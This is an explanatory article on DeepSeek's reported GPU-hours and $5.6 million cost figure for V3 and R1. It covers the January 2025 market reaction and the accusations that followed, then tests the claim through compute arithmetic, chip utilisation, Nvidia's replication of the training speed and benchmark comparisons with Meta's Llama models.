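# DeepSeek's training cost claims for V3 and R1, and how outsiders tested them

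## What DeepSeek reported and why it was disputed

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 it released a model called V3 and reported that training had taken 2.788 million graphics-processor hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests. Within a week the $5.6 million figure was in headlines around the world, and executives, investors and officials were arguing over whether to believe it.

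DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, three computer scientists founded the fund in 2016 to trade by algorithm, and it used its trading profits to set up an AI subsidiary in 2019. By 2022 High-Flyer had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025). The US government restricted sales of those chips to China soon afterwards. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in 2023, with the fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng as chief executive. So although DeepSeek was new when it trained V3, it had money and could draw on the hardware and experience its parent had built up over years.

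### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

A language model processes text as tokens, which are typically words or parts of words, and uses the tokens so far to calculate which one is likely to come next. This calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens in an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model produced by pretraining is called the base model.

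Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining and uses the model's own answers. To make R1, DeepSeek took V3's base model and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic. The model generated many answers to each question, and DeepSeek scored them, with one reward for a correct result and another for setting out the reasoning in the required format. Training then made answers like the better-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeated. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek ran further rounds of training before releasing R1, all starting from V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* criticizes public discussion for repeatedly confusing the two stages, since R1 and V3 share the same pretraining run.

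V3 is also a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Most of V3's layers have 256 of these "experts", and a routing step sends each token to eight of them. Each of these layers also has one further expert that handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process any one token. The arithmetic needed for training depends on the number of these "active parameters" rather than the total, so a model of this kind can be very large and still comparatively cheap to train.

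The dispute involved two measures of the training itself, training compute and GPU-hours. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Converting between the two requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into the model's own calculations. Chips lose the rest to such things as waiting for data from other chips. DeepSeek reported GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, with equal computing speed but slower links between chips.

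### The cost table and the sentence after it

DeepSeek published its figures on 26 December 2024 in the technical report that accompanied V3. It gave the GPU-hours for each training stage and converted them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training the model to handle longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
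| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining makes up about 96 percent of the total. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to the 2,664,000 hours in the table and a run of a little under two months.

DeepSeek claimed to have measured GPU-hours. The dollar column converts those hours at an assumed hourly price and does not record what DeepSeek spent. At $3 an hour, the same run would have been listed at $8.4 million. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, which cost far more than $5.5 million to assemble, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*.

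Directly after the total, DeepSeek stated that the figures covered "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and left out the "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to see what it contributes. The $5.576 million, as DeepSeek presented it, therefore covers only the final run, the training that produced the released model.

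Much of the news coverage dropped the caveat. A New York Times story, which ran in Malaysia on 24 January as The Star's *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025), correctly attributed the figure to V3 and described it as about $6 million "in raw computing power". But it did not mention the costs the figure excluded, and it compared the sum with what Meta had "spent building its latest AI technology". Three days later, SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) wrongly attributed the figure to R1, which it described as "trained for just $5.6 million".

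CNN partly corrected its story that day. In the morning version of *A shocking Chinese AI advancement called DeepSeek is sending US stocks plunging*, Goldman and Egan introduced R1 and wrote that the company had spent $5.6 million "training its newest AI model". They later changed this to "computing power for its base model", which is right. In both versions, they compared the sum with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies spend on AI. Clarifying the difference between R1 and V3 would not have fixed this comparison, because it sets one training run against whole corporate budgets.

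DeepSeek had at that point published no cost for R1 at all. Its paper on the model did not even describe the hardware, according to heise's *DeepSeek*, an article from the German technology site. (A figure of $294,000 came out later, but it covers only R1's reinforcement learning, as AllMind AI's *Sorry, but DeepSeek didn’t really train its flagship model for $294,000* explains.)

### The market falls and the accusations begin

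On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025), a Reuters story in The Kathmandu Post. The Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent. Shares in power companies that expected to supply AI data centres also fell, with Constellation Energy down 21 percent. By then, DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, the industry had been buying too many chips. The attention R1 drew led people to V3's cost table, which had been public for a month.

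The first accusations concerned chips. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not talk about because of US export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds competing models, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Ted Mortonson of the investment firm Baird also doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s, and put little trust in what Chinese companies say. McKenna (2025) quoted all three in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, published in Fortune on the day of the crash. None of them pointed to an error in the GPU-hours in those remarks.

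Gavin Baker of the hedge fund Atreides Management, who had read the technical report, wrote that a $6 million run could produce a model of R1's quality, provided the developer had already put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into research and had access to much larger clusters. As evidence, he quoted DeepSeek's statement that its cost figure excluded prior research. He also thought DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and if DeepSeek did this, OpenAI would have borne part of the cost of R1's abilities.

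Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, went further. He wrote on 28 January that the "$5M number is bogus", in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Palmer Luckey Accuses DeepSeek Of Lying About AI Model Costs*. He also said in a television interview, covered in Fox Business' *Tech mogul doubts DeepSeek claims, says US media fell for 'CCP propaganda'*, that DeepSeek had put out the number "specifically to harm U.S. companies". The timing counts against this theory, because DeepSeek had published the figure, with its caveat, a month before the crash, and the press confused V3 with R1. Mowshowitz would not call the episode a Chinese "psyop" and thought "we mostly did this to ourselves".

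David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted on 31 January that the $6 million was "highly misleading" because it left out research and the purchase of equipment, and that it "at best describes the cost of the final training run only". Fox Business noted in *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models* that DeepSeek had already disclosed that the figure excluded research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was milder on 10 February, calling the idea that DeepSeek had developed its system for under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" in an interview reported by Sun and Mackenzie (2025) in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*.

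### The defence from researchers

Specialists had begun to discuss the number well before the crash, and most of them believed it but objected to how people used it. Soon after V3's release, Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models at the American institute Ai2, praised the model's efficiency in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, but warned that pricing a model by its final run is "deceptive". He later added a note saying he was criticizing the public reaction, since DeepSeek had itself stated the figure's limits. Companies commonly boast about how much compute they have, but Lambert thought a Chinese company short of chips would rather boast about how little it needs, which gave DeepSeek a motive to publish the figure.

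On the day of the crash, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, reprinted DeepSeek's whole paragraph, including its statement of what the figure left out. "So no, you can't replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million," Thompson concluded. But he argued that the figure for the run was plausible to anyone who understood V3's design, and that "the burden of proof is on the doubters". Epoch AI came to the same view and found "no evidence they are underreporting costs".

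Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic and had little reason to flatter a competitor, also supported DeepSeek's claim. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued for keeping advanced chips out of China but took the $6 million cost "at face value". He rejected the comparison with the billions that American companies spend, because DeepSeek also had far more money and chips than it used for its headline model. Unlike most other defenders, he noted that outsiders can verify V3's size, because DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download, but not how many tokens it was trained on. Training compute is proportional to both, so an error in the token count would change the compute estimate by the same percentage.

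### Three questions in one dispute

Many of these people made compatible claims. Wang spoke about the chips DeepSeek owned, Baker about the research before V3, and Thompson about a single two-month training run. A company can own many times 2,048 chips, spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and still train its released model in 2.788 million GPU-hours.

Of these matters, DeepSeek's table covers only how much compute the final run used. Outsiders can check that figure directly against V3's published design, by using its active parameters and training tokens to estimate how many operations the training needed and whether the reported GPU-hours would suffice. They can also check it less directly by comparing V3's test scores with those of models whose training compute is known. R1 adds the cost of reinforcement learning, which outsiders had to estimate until DeepSeek disclosed it.

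The cost of the whole project includes experiments, failed attempts, salaries, data and machines. The relevant evidence is company spending, because the GPU-hours of the final run are almost no help in judging whether that total was high or low.

The evidence on what hardware DeepSeek had comes from analysts' counts of its chips and the history of export controls. This question has legal significance that the other two questions lack because, according to Amodei, the US government allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023 but had banned the H100 from the start. A large hidden stock of chips would have made a larger hidden training run possible, but it would not show that one took place.

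Much of the suspicion arose because V3 seemed too good for the compute DeepSeek reported. Judging a developer's claim about training compute by how well the model performs is called capability-based verification, and it works only to the extent that capability and compute rise together. V3 and R1 are a useful test of this because they share the same pretraining and differ in what DeepSeek did afterwards.

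## Whether the reported GPU-hours fit the model's size and data

V3's active parameters and training tokens determine how much arithmetic its pretraining required. Dividing that amount by the reported GPU-hours gives the speed at which each chip must have worked. If that speed is faster than an H800 can run, the reported hours are too low. If it is close to what other engineers get from similar chips, the claim is at least plausible.

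### From tokens to operations per second

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which adds four more. For V3, only the active parameters count. Yan, Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, a technical report on Nvidia's training software, give the same rule. For V3's pretraining it comes to:

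6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining equal 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the number of operations by this figure gives about 343 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU.

The faster version of the H800 peaks at about 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, its fastest useful mode. Training at that speed throughout would have taken about 461,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many, well above the minimum the hardware allows. Epoch AI wrote that the real mystery was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive", since it thought DeepSeek's hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

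DeepSeek's numbers are also consistent with each other. Running 2,048 chips for 3.7 days takes about 182,000 GPU-hours, which matches the reported 180,000 per trillion tokens, allowing for rounding. The pretraining total in the cost table is exactly 14.8 times 180,000, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated it from a typical rate instead of adding up a log of the whole run. If so, the total may not include time lost to crashes and restarts, although a tenth more time would add only five or six days. The hours would also not be independent evidence for the token count, because DeepSeek would have calculated the hours from it.

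### Why published utilisation figures disagree

Utilisation is the speed per chip divided by the chip's peak. Three published estimates for V3 all use DeepSeek's reported hours but differ because they assume different peaks and count different operations. Epoch AI put utilisation at 23 percent, the blog post *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* at 20.2 percent, and feifeibear (2025), in the script *DPSKV3MFU*, at about 39 percent.

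An H800 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's large multiplications and more precise numbers elsewhere, so neither peak speed fits the run exactly. Comparing the same run with the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit peak halves the percentage.

The H800 also comes as either a PCIe card, which plugs into a standard server slot, or a faster SXM module, which sits on a board with seven others. Epoch AI assumed PCIe cards with an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second. In *Cost and Efficiency of DeepSeek*, a post for the training-software company Ceramic, Costello (2025) also used a PCIe peak and reached the same 23 percent.

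DeepSeek almost certainly used SXM modules. Its V3 technical report described servers with eight chips joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast connections within a server, whereas PCIe cards can use NVLink only in pairs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, identified the hardware as the "H800 GPU SXM". Its utilisation figures are consistent only with a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, which is the SXM's. On that module, 343 trillion operations a second is 35 percent of the 16-bit peak and 17 percent of the 8-bit peak.

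*DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* did use the SXM's 8-bit peak, but lowered it from about 2,000 trillion to 1,700 trillion operations per second because DeepSeek had set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data between chips, and those units could not do the model's arithmetic. Subtracting them is optional. It measures how well DeepSeek used the part of each chip it had assigned to calculation, rather than the whole chip.

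The remaining differences come from attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with earlier ones. The six-operation rule leaves most of this out because the number of comparisons depends on the length of the text, not the number of parameters. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, went through the model layer by layer and put utilisation at 37.2 percent of the 16-bit peak, then 36.2 percent after correcting the units, with 39.0 percent as an upper estimate. DeepSeek's engineers counted 250 billion operations per token, against 222 billion under the simple rule. That raises V3's pretraining compute from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its utilisation to 38.9 percent. The engineers also reported 43.7 percent, which includes comparisons with later tokens that the model is not allowed to use.

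| Calculation | Operations counted per token | Peak used, in trillions a second | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-operation rule | 222 billion | 1,979 (8-bit, SXM) | 17% |
| *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* | 222 billion | 1,700 (8-bit, SXM, less the units moving data) | 20.2% |
| Epoch AI | 222 billion | 1,500 (8-bit, PCIe) | 23% |
| Six-operation rule | 222 billion | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 35% |
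| Zhao and colleagues | 250 billion | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 38.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, all attention comparisons | about 280 billion | 989 (16-bit, SXM) | 43.7% |

feifeibear posted the 39 percent estimate in January 2025, four months before DeepSeek published 38.9 percent. The agreement shows that outsiders could count V3's operations accurately from public information. It is no check on the hours, which both calculations took from DeepSeek.

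The 16-bit peak is more useful for comparing V3 with other large models, because most of them trained in 16-bit arithmetic. Meta reported reaching 38 percent of that peak with its Llama 3 405B model, according to *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*. By this measure, DeepSeek's chips did useful arithmetic at about the same pace as Meta's. That is a good result for a mixture-of-experts model on chips with slow links, but not an astonishing one, because DeepSeek also had the help of 8-bit arithmetic.

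### Where the rest of the chips' time went

A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but needs much more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, so most tokens had to travel to other chips and back in each of the 58 layers that contain experts. Yan and colleagues report that in designs like V3's, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time if engineers do nothing to reduce it.

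Epoch AI estimated how serious the problem was for V3. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which take two bytes each at 16-bit precision. Sending these numbers to eight experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, moves about 10²⁰ bytes. If everything goes over InfiniBand, the network between servers, and each of the 2,048 chips receives 50 gigabytes a second, the transfers take 11 days and 7 hours. That covers only the trip to the experts while the model makes its predictions. The results also have to come back, and the backward pass repeats both trips, so all four transfers would take about 45 days. At 40 gigabytes a second, which DeepSeek's engineers treat as the realistic speed, they would take 56 days, longer than the whole run.

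Zhao and colleagues describe how DeepSeek cut this traffic. It divided each layer's 256 experts into eight groups of 32 and put each group on one server. The router could send a token to experts on at most four servers. A token bound for several experts on the same server crossed InfiniBand once, then travelled over faster NVLink connections to the right chips. This reduced the crossings per token from eight to at most four. DeepSeek also sent tokens out as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data again, though it kept the returning results at higher precision.

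Applying these changes to Epoch AI's calculation cuts the time for the outward trip to a quarter and for the return trip to half. If the backward pass takes the same time, the total is around 17 days at 50 gigabytes a second, or 21 days at 40. That is still between 30 and 40 percent of the run, but the chips did not have to sit idle during it, because DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, had each chip calculate on one portion of the data while another was in transit.

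In DeepSeek's measurements, a training step took 19.9 seconds. Chips still spent about two of those seconds in "bubbles", idle gaps in which a chip waits for work from the chips before or after it.

8-bit arithmetic also sped up training less than its peak speed suggests. On this generation of chips, training at this precision works well only if each small block of numbers has its own scaling factor, and applying these factors uses some of the time saved. *Memory*, one of a 2026 series of engineering analyses of V3, therefore calls the nominal doubling of speed optimistic. DeepSeek tested the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3, and reported a loss of accuracy below 0.25 percent.

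V3 also had to fit in the memory of the 2,048 chips. During training, a chip must store parameters, the changes to be made to them and many intermediate results. A naive implementation would need more than 100 times the memory of one chip. *Memory* accounts for dividing the model among chips, recalculating some intermediate results and using 8-bit storage, and calculates that each chip's share fits into its 80 gigabytes with about 18 to spare. The paper did not test this, but Nvidia's engineers got the same design to run in under 80 gigabytes per chip.

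### Measured speeds for the V3 design

The most direct measurement comes from DeepSeek, where Zhao and colleagues trained V3 on 2,048 chips with two network layouts to see whether the cheaper one slowed training. Training ran at almost the same speed on both, at 272.8 billion and 272.5 billion tokens a day. The first figure works out to 180,200 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported in December 2024.

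The paper broke the training step into its parts, which add up correctly, though a company that had invented its original figure could have invented this one too. DeepSeek had by then released some of the software that made the speed possible, so outsiders could run part of its system on their own machines. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) announced five releases over one week in February, among them DeepEP, the code that moves tokens between experts. DeepSeek also published profiling data, which record how long each operation takes.

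Nvidia ran the closest thing to an independent test. Yan and colleagues trained the V3 design on 1,024 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic and DeepEP. Each chip processed 1,412 tokens and performed 368 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 197,000 GPU-hours, 9 percent more than DeepSeek reported. Pretraining on all 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost $5.8 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

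Nvidia's test is strong evidence that the claimed speed is achievable. DeepSeek's figure had helped to bring down Nvidia's share price, so Nvidia had no obvious reason to support it, although it does have an interest in showing that its chips run fast. The test had one advantage over real training, because Nvidia forced the router to share tokens evenly among the experts. In an ordinary run, some experts get too many tokens while others sit idle.

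The 9 percent gap between DeepSeek's result and Nvidia's is small enough to come from differences in software and setup, though a sceptic could ask how DeepSeek, in 2024 and on chips with slower links, beat the chips' own maker in 2026. Part of the reason may be that DeepSeek designed V3 and its training software together for one particular cluster, while Nvidia's software has to serve many models. Nvidia's engineers wrote that their settings might not be the best possible. They also split the attention layers across pairs of chips, which DeepSeek avoided and which adds communication.

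Less thoroughly tuned systems did much worse. The cloud company Nebius trained the 671-billion-parameter design on 256 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and reached 11.2 percent utilisation, which rose to 14.0 percent when it added DeepSeek's DeepEP code. Nebius did not state which peak it used, and a percentage of a B200's peak represents more arithmetic than the same percentage of an H800's. If DeepSeek had managed only 14 percent of its chips' 16-bit peak, pretraining would have taken 6.6 million GPU-hours. The claim therefore depends on DeepSeek's engineers having tuned their system well, and the speed-up Nebius got from their code is some evidence that they did.

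Later results show how much training speed depends on software. In 2026, Nvidia reported 1,648 trillion operations a second per chip for the V3 design on its GB300 system, after raising the speed by half in six months without changing the hardware. With another software framework, JAX, the speed improved nearly tenfold over six months. Predicting the GPU-hours therefore requires knowing how well the developer's software works, as well as the model and the chip.

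MLCommons, an industry body that runs comparisons of AI hardware, added V3 to its MLPerf training benchmarks in 2026. CoreWeave finished the V3 benchmark in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300 chips, or about 276 GPU-hours. The run stopped when the model reached a set quality target, far short of repeating DeepSeek's training run. MLPerf results are useful for comparing computer systems, but they cannot show how much compute the original V3 needed.

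V3's 343 trillion operations a second per chip falls between the rates for two earlier DeepSeek models. Costello quotes DeepSeek's reported figures of 300,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model without experts, and 173,000 for V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 21 billion active parameters. Under the six-operation rule, these correspond to about 372 trillion and 202 trillion operations a second per chip.

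The jump of about 70 percent from V2 to V3 most needs explaining. 8-bit arithmetic and better overlap of communication with computation may explain it, but even with both, V3 did not reach the speed DeepSeek had reported for its older, simpler model. Costello, whose company sells faster training software, thought all of DeepSeek's runs were inefficient and used too many GPU-hours for the work. Epoch AI was also puzzled by the high number of GPU-hours, whereas the public accusation was that DeepSeek had reported fewer than it used.

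### What a large understatement would require

If pretraining really took ten times the reported GPU-hours, or 26.6 million, the GPUs must have processed tokens more slowly or processed more of them, because the number of active parameters is fixed.

If the token count is right, each chip averaged only 34 trillion operations a second, about 3.5 percent of its 16-bit peak. This is possible, since the tenfold gain with JAX shows that a system can start out extremely slow. But DeepSeek would have had to run its most important model at a tenth of the speed Nvidia later got from the same design, even though it already had the communication code that helped Nvidia reach that speed. It would also have had no reason to accept this, because chips were its scarcest resource.

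If training V3 took ten times the reported GPU-hours at the reported speed, DeepSeek used 148 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. On 2,048 chips, that would take 542 days. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 about 230 days later, so a run that began after V2's release would have needed at least 4,800 chips working without a break. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 chips to the network on which it trained V3. For the true figure to be ten times higher, DeepSeek must therefore have hidden a larger cluster or started much earlier.

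A combination of more data and lower utilisation is easier to imagine. Training on about 47 trillion tokens at 11 percent utilisation would also take ten times the reported GPU-hours, and neither number is absurd on its own. Still, DeepSeek would have had to misstate both the amount of data and the training speed, then publish a false measurement of that speed five months later.

The arithmetic makes a tenfold understatement very hard to believe, but it provides almost no evidence against a twofold one. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 30 trillion tokens at the speed it reported, pretraining would have taken about 110 days and 5.4 million GPU-hours, worth $10.8 million. The calculations about chips, memory and communication would all look just as reasonable as they do now.

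### The token count

As Amodei pointed out, anyone can check the model's size from the files DeepSeek released. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in the published configuration file: 58 layers, 256 experts in each layer, three tables of numbers per expert, and 2,048 × 7,168 numbers in each table. By this calculation, the experts contain about 653 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, leaving around 18 billion for the rest of the model.

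The active parameters can be counted the same way. The nine experts that each token uses per layer have 23 billion parameters in total. Based on the dimensions in Baobao Algorithm Notes, attention adds about 11.4 billion, and the first three layers, which have no experts to choose between, add 1.2 billion. The tables that convert tokens into numbers and back account for most of the rest of the 37 billion. People run the model every day, so someone would have noticed if DeepSeek had understated this number.

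Outsiders have no comparable way to check the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens. Training on more tokens doesn't change a model's size, and the finished model contains no count of them. DeepSeek did not release V3's training data. The throughput its engineers measured gives tokens per day but not the number of days. Nvidia's test shows how long training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take, but not whether DeepSeek used that many. Epoch AI called the figure reasonable and in line with other models of V3's size, and assumed it was valid.

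A developer that wanted to make its training look cheap would do best to understate the number of training tokens. It could then understate the GPU-hours in proportion, and the implied utilisation would stay believable. But training on more text usually makes a model better, so a large amount of hidden data should make the model perform better than its stated compute would predict.

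## Whether V3 scored too well for its training compute

Some sceptics thought V3 performed too well for the training compute DeepSeek reported. V3 equalled or beat models whose developers had published compute figures several times as high. Epoch AI gave this as one reason people doubted V3's figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its example was Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained with around twice as much compute and which did significantly worse on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

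V3's high scores are evidence of hidden compute only if different developers need roughly the same compute to reach the same score. Meta's models are good for testing this premise because Meta published their sizes, token counts and GPU-hours.

### V3 and Meta's Llama models

The mismatch looks worse when V3 is compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The run took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, a figure that also appears in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. That is 11 times the total DeepSeek reported for V3. Meta also used about 11.5 times as many operations, nearly the same ratio, because its chips did arithmetic at about the same pace as DeepSeek's.

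Nearly all of this gap comes from Meta's decision to make Llama 3.1 405B a dense model, in which every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. V3 uses 37 billion for each token, so Meta needed 11 times as much arithmetic per token, while the two companies' token counts differ by only about 5 percent. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. DeepSeek's figure is believable only if a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token can perform as well as a dense model with 405 billion.

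DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the base models. Their scores are more useful here than those of the finished chatbots, which have had further training that can raise scores with little compute. DeepSeek also tested Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen2.5 72B took 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Test of the base model | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
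|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, in 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 | 38 | 7.8 |
| Text prediction, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 87.1 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
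| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

V3 was well ahead of Llama in mathematics, coding and the harder exam questions, level on recall of facts, and behind on reading comprehension. Llama was about 1 percent better at text prediction, which is the test closest to what pretraining optimises. This was measured in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction.

V3 did not beat Llama at everything, and its largest leads were in areas where the choice of training text matters a great deal. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, V3 scored 90.1 and Llama 72.5, which is unsurprising because only 8 percent of Llama's training text was multilingual. The text-prediction result is harder to explain this way. V3 came within 1 percent of a model trained with 11 times as much compute, and careful selection of maths problems would not produce that result.

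DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but outside results point the same way. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives V3 133.0 and Llama 3.1 405B 129.0, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3* and *Llama 3.1-405B*, which use a newer version of the index, list 132 and 128. For scale, Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models gain about 6 points a year.

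The individual results behind the index are uneven too. V3 solved 65 percent of the hardest MATH problems, and Llama solved 50 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V3 scored 57 percent and Llama 51 percent. Llama did slightly better on SimpleBench, which tests everyday reasoning, with 23 percent to V3's 19. The two scored the same on ForecastBench, which tests predictions of real events.

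V3's lead over the smaller Llama depends on the version, because Meta kept improving the model. Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 2.4 times V3's compute, and had an ECI score of 122.5, about 10 points below V3. The 3.1 version, released in July, scored 125.4. The 3.3 version, released less than three weeks before V3, scored 127.5, about 5 points below V3. According to Lambert's Interconnects post, Llama 3.3 was a better post-training of the 3.1 base models, so Meta gained the last two points or so without a new pretraining run.

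A sceptic could argue that the 11-fold figure understates the problem, since V3 also scored higher than the 405B model. Meta used 4.8 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 70B model and gained 3.6 points. If that relation continued, Meta would have needed roughly six times the 405B model's compute to reach V3's score. This calculation is fragile because Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, which narrowed the difference between them. But it shows how suspicious V3's score looks to anyone who treats Llama as the standard.

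### Whether yearly progress can close the gap

Defenders of DeepSeek's figure mostly answered that compute efficiency, or how much developers get from each operation, keeps improving with better model designs, training methods and data. Epoch AI was not surprised that Llama 3 70B did worse than V3, since Llama lacked many of V3's innovations, and suspected that DeepSeek also had better data. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of four each year. They also pointed out that people were comparing V3 with GPT-4o, which was already seven months old when V3 appeared.

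Amodei made the most explicit calculation. He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. An equally good model should therefore have been three to four times cheaper by the time he wrote. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for about another factor of two in cost, so V3 would have been "on trend" if it had cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

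This fits the few numbers available. Amodei put Sonnet's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars, and eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Sonnet took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, also about eight times V3's compute. But Amodei's factor of two for quality is a judgment, and Epoch AI's index suggests it is generous to his own company's model, since V3 scored slightly above the June 2024 version of Sonnet. Sonnet did remain better at practical programming. In DeepSeek's own tests, the October version fixed 50.8 percent of a set of real software problems, compared with 42.0 percent for V3.

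The fourfold rate is also less certain than it looks. In 2020, Amodei's team at OpenAI published a measured rate of about 1.68-fold a year, which excluded gains from better hardware and from running the model on it more efficiently. Amodei guessed four because he thought progress had sped up since then and that the rate should include those gains. His guess is reasonable for a gap in cost, but the gap between V3 and Llama is in the number of operations, which cheaper or faster chips don't reduce.

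Patel and colleagues added that Amodei believed in gains of up to tenfold. In his essay, however, Amodei uses that figure for the gain from a rare single innovation and for the fall in price from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not as a yearly rate.

If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the same score takes *g*ᵗ times less compute after *t* years. Dividing the gap of 11.5 by *g*ᵗ gives the part that these rates don't explain.

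| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Gap left after 5 months | Gap left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold (measured in 2020) | 9.2-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 6.4-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.2-fold |

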